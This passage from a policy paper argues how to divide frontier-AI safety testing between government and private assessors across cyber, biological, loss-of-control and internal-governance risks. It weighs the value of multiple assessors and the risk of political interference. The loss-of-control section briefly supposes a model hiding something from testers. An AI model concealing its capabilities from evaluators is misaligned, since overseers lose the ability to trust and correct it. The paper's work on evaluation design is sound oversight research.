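In the release example, each extra percentage point of dangerous models caught is worth about $1m per model tested. If assessors' errors are independent, a second assessor is worth about $21m and a third about $6m. If half the errors are shared, those figures fall to $12m and $2m. At $10m per assessment, the second would be worth paying for in either case, but the third wouldn't.

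This counts only missed dangers. If each assessor also wrongly fails 5% of safe models, adding a second assessor raises the share that fail at least one assessment to 9.75%. So when two assessors disagree, a further test makes more sense than automatically stopping the release.

The gain from having several assessors depends on their using different methods, and even small differences can matter. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's score. Having many participants doesn't guarantee such differences. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Institutes that only supplied questions or translations had little chance to catch mistakes in how the others ran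 the tests.

A public tester and a private one are more likely to miss different problems than two teams in the same agency. They also face different pressures, since the public tester depends on politicians and the private one on its next contract.

### Four kinds of assessment

The best division of work depends on the danger. The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments and cases above. Internal governance here means how a company makes decisions about risk, who is responsible for them, and whether its staff follow its rules.

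| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Internal governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for classified knowledge | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| How far a contract can specify quality | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Information hazard | High until someone fixes the flaw | High and lasting | Medium | Low |
| Pace of change in methods | Fast | Medium | Fast | Slow |
| Danger of political interference | High | Medium | Medium | High |

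Government testers are better suited to tasks that involve secret knowledge or lasting information hazards, because they can keep both inside secure buildings. Private testers are better suited to tasks whose methods change quickly. If a contract can't specify the quality of the work, a private tester should have no way to profit from doing less. Where the danger of political interference is high, someone whom the officials in charge of testing can't dismiss should check the work. The division below follows from these rules.

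| | Sets the standard | Runs the tests | Checks the tests | Change that would reverse the choice of tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Government | Private security firms, with government staff for secret targets | A cleared research centre that the NSA doesn't sponsor | If most of the work needed classified knowledge, government staff would do it all |
| Biological weapons | Government, with outside scientists | Government staff, using some privately written tests | A second body with cleared scientists | If little of it needed classified knowledge, private laboratories would do most of it |
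| Loss of control | Government, in broad terms | Nonprofits paid from a common fund | Government staff and a second private group | If new methods became less important, government staff would do it |
| Internal governance | Government | Private auditors assigned to companies | A public body that inspects auditors | If the information were highly dangerous, cleared officials would do it |

Government sets the standard in every row because a standard determines how much risk the public has to accept. As Khan points out, whoever writes the benchmark also decides what counts as dangerous. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers and rely partly on their measurements. Khan would let companies contribute expertise, but the methods would be published and independently validated, and the public body would have the final say.

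*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a European taskforce that would update test standards about once a year, approve private assessors and audit everyone's results, including those of the EU's AI Office. Because the taskforce would both set the standards and oversee their use, it might be slow to notice a flaw in them. Kalkar and colleagues would have separate institutions try out test methods, which could reveal such a flaw.

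#### Cyberattack

Private security firms already know a great deal about finding flaws in ordinary software, and their methods change quickly. Government staff are needed mainly for work on secret targets and for judging what a hostile state could do with a model. The NSA has a conflict of interest, so another organization should do the check.

If classified intelligence about attackers regularly changed the verdict on a model, the rating for classified knowledge would rise to high, and government staff should run all the tests. Officials could check whether it does by comparing private firms' verdicts on ten models with verdicts on the same models that draw on classified intelligence.

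#### Biological weapons

The high rating for classified knowledge is open to dispute because private organisations such as SecureBio and Scale AI have already written tests of biological and chemical risks. But a set of questions can't establish whether a model would help someone complete a weapon, and details of past weapons programmes may help assessors judge this.

The results of this work can stay dangerous for a long time, which is another reason to prefer government staff. Private laboratories could still take over most of the work if they showed that it required no secret information and that they could protect the results.

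#### Loss of control

The cases for public and private testers conflict most on tasks where a contract can't specify quality and innovation matters. In Hart and colleagues' model, the first condition favours public employees and the second favours contractors. Paying nonprofits from a common fund is a compromise that reduces the incentive to skimp on quality while keeping access to new ideas.

The standard has to be broad because testers often design these tests as they run them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the boundary between designing and running a test can be blurred. A tester who suspects that a model is hiding something may have to invent a new test during the assessment. Government could set the questions to answer and the evidence to record, and leave the method to the tester.

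If researchers settled on good methods, innovation would matter less, and government staff could run the tests without falling behind. If a contract could also specify those methods fully, competing firms could do the work just as well and probably more cheaply.

#### Internal governance

An auditor can check most of a company's written rules against its records, so a contract can specify much of the audit. Brundage and colleagues explain that the audit has to cover more than one product because an auditor might find a company's best-known model well controlled and miss a riskier one that only its staff can use. Interviews might also reveal that staff cut corners, but interviewing is harder to specify in a contract, so the public inspectors should repeat some of the interviews.

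On-site inspection is common in nuclear power, but Charnock and colleagues say most outside evaluators of frontier AI haven't had access to developers' live internal systems. Private auditors would need that access. Giving it to officials instead would let a hostile government search a company's internal records for something to use against it. This is a real concern after the administration's unlawful treatment of Anthropic.

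Protecting against theft is the part of governance most likely to need government staff. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. A detailed list of weaknesses in a company's defences would help a foreign spy. Intelligence agencies also know more than most auditors about how such spies work.

#### When officials interfere

Hiring private testers doesn't by itself prevent political interference. Hart and colleagues note that corrupt politicians tend to favour contractors, who can bribe them for contracts, while politicians who want to reward supporters with jobs prefer to keep work in-house. A government willing to alter its own test results could also give contracts to firms that write the reports it wants. Whether testing is public or private, it would help to give whoever assigns the testers a fixed term and to require that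 each verdict be published.

The risk of political interference also differs between countries. UK AISI has continued to publish findings about frontier models, while its American counterpart, CAISI, has stopped. If Britain has less political interference, its institute could reasonably run more of the tests itself, although it would still need access from American developers.
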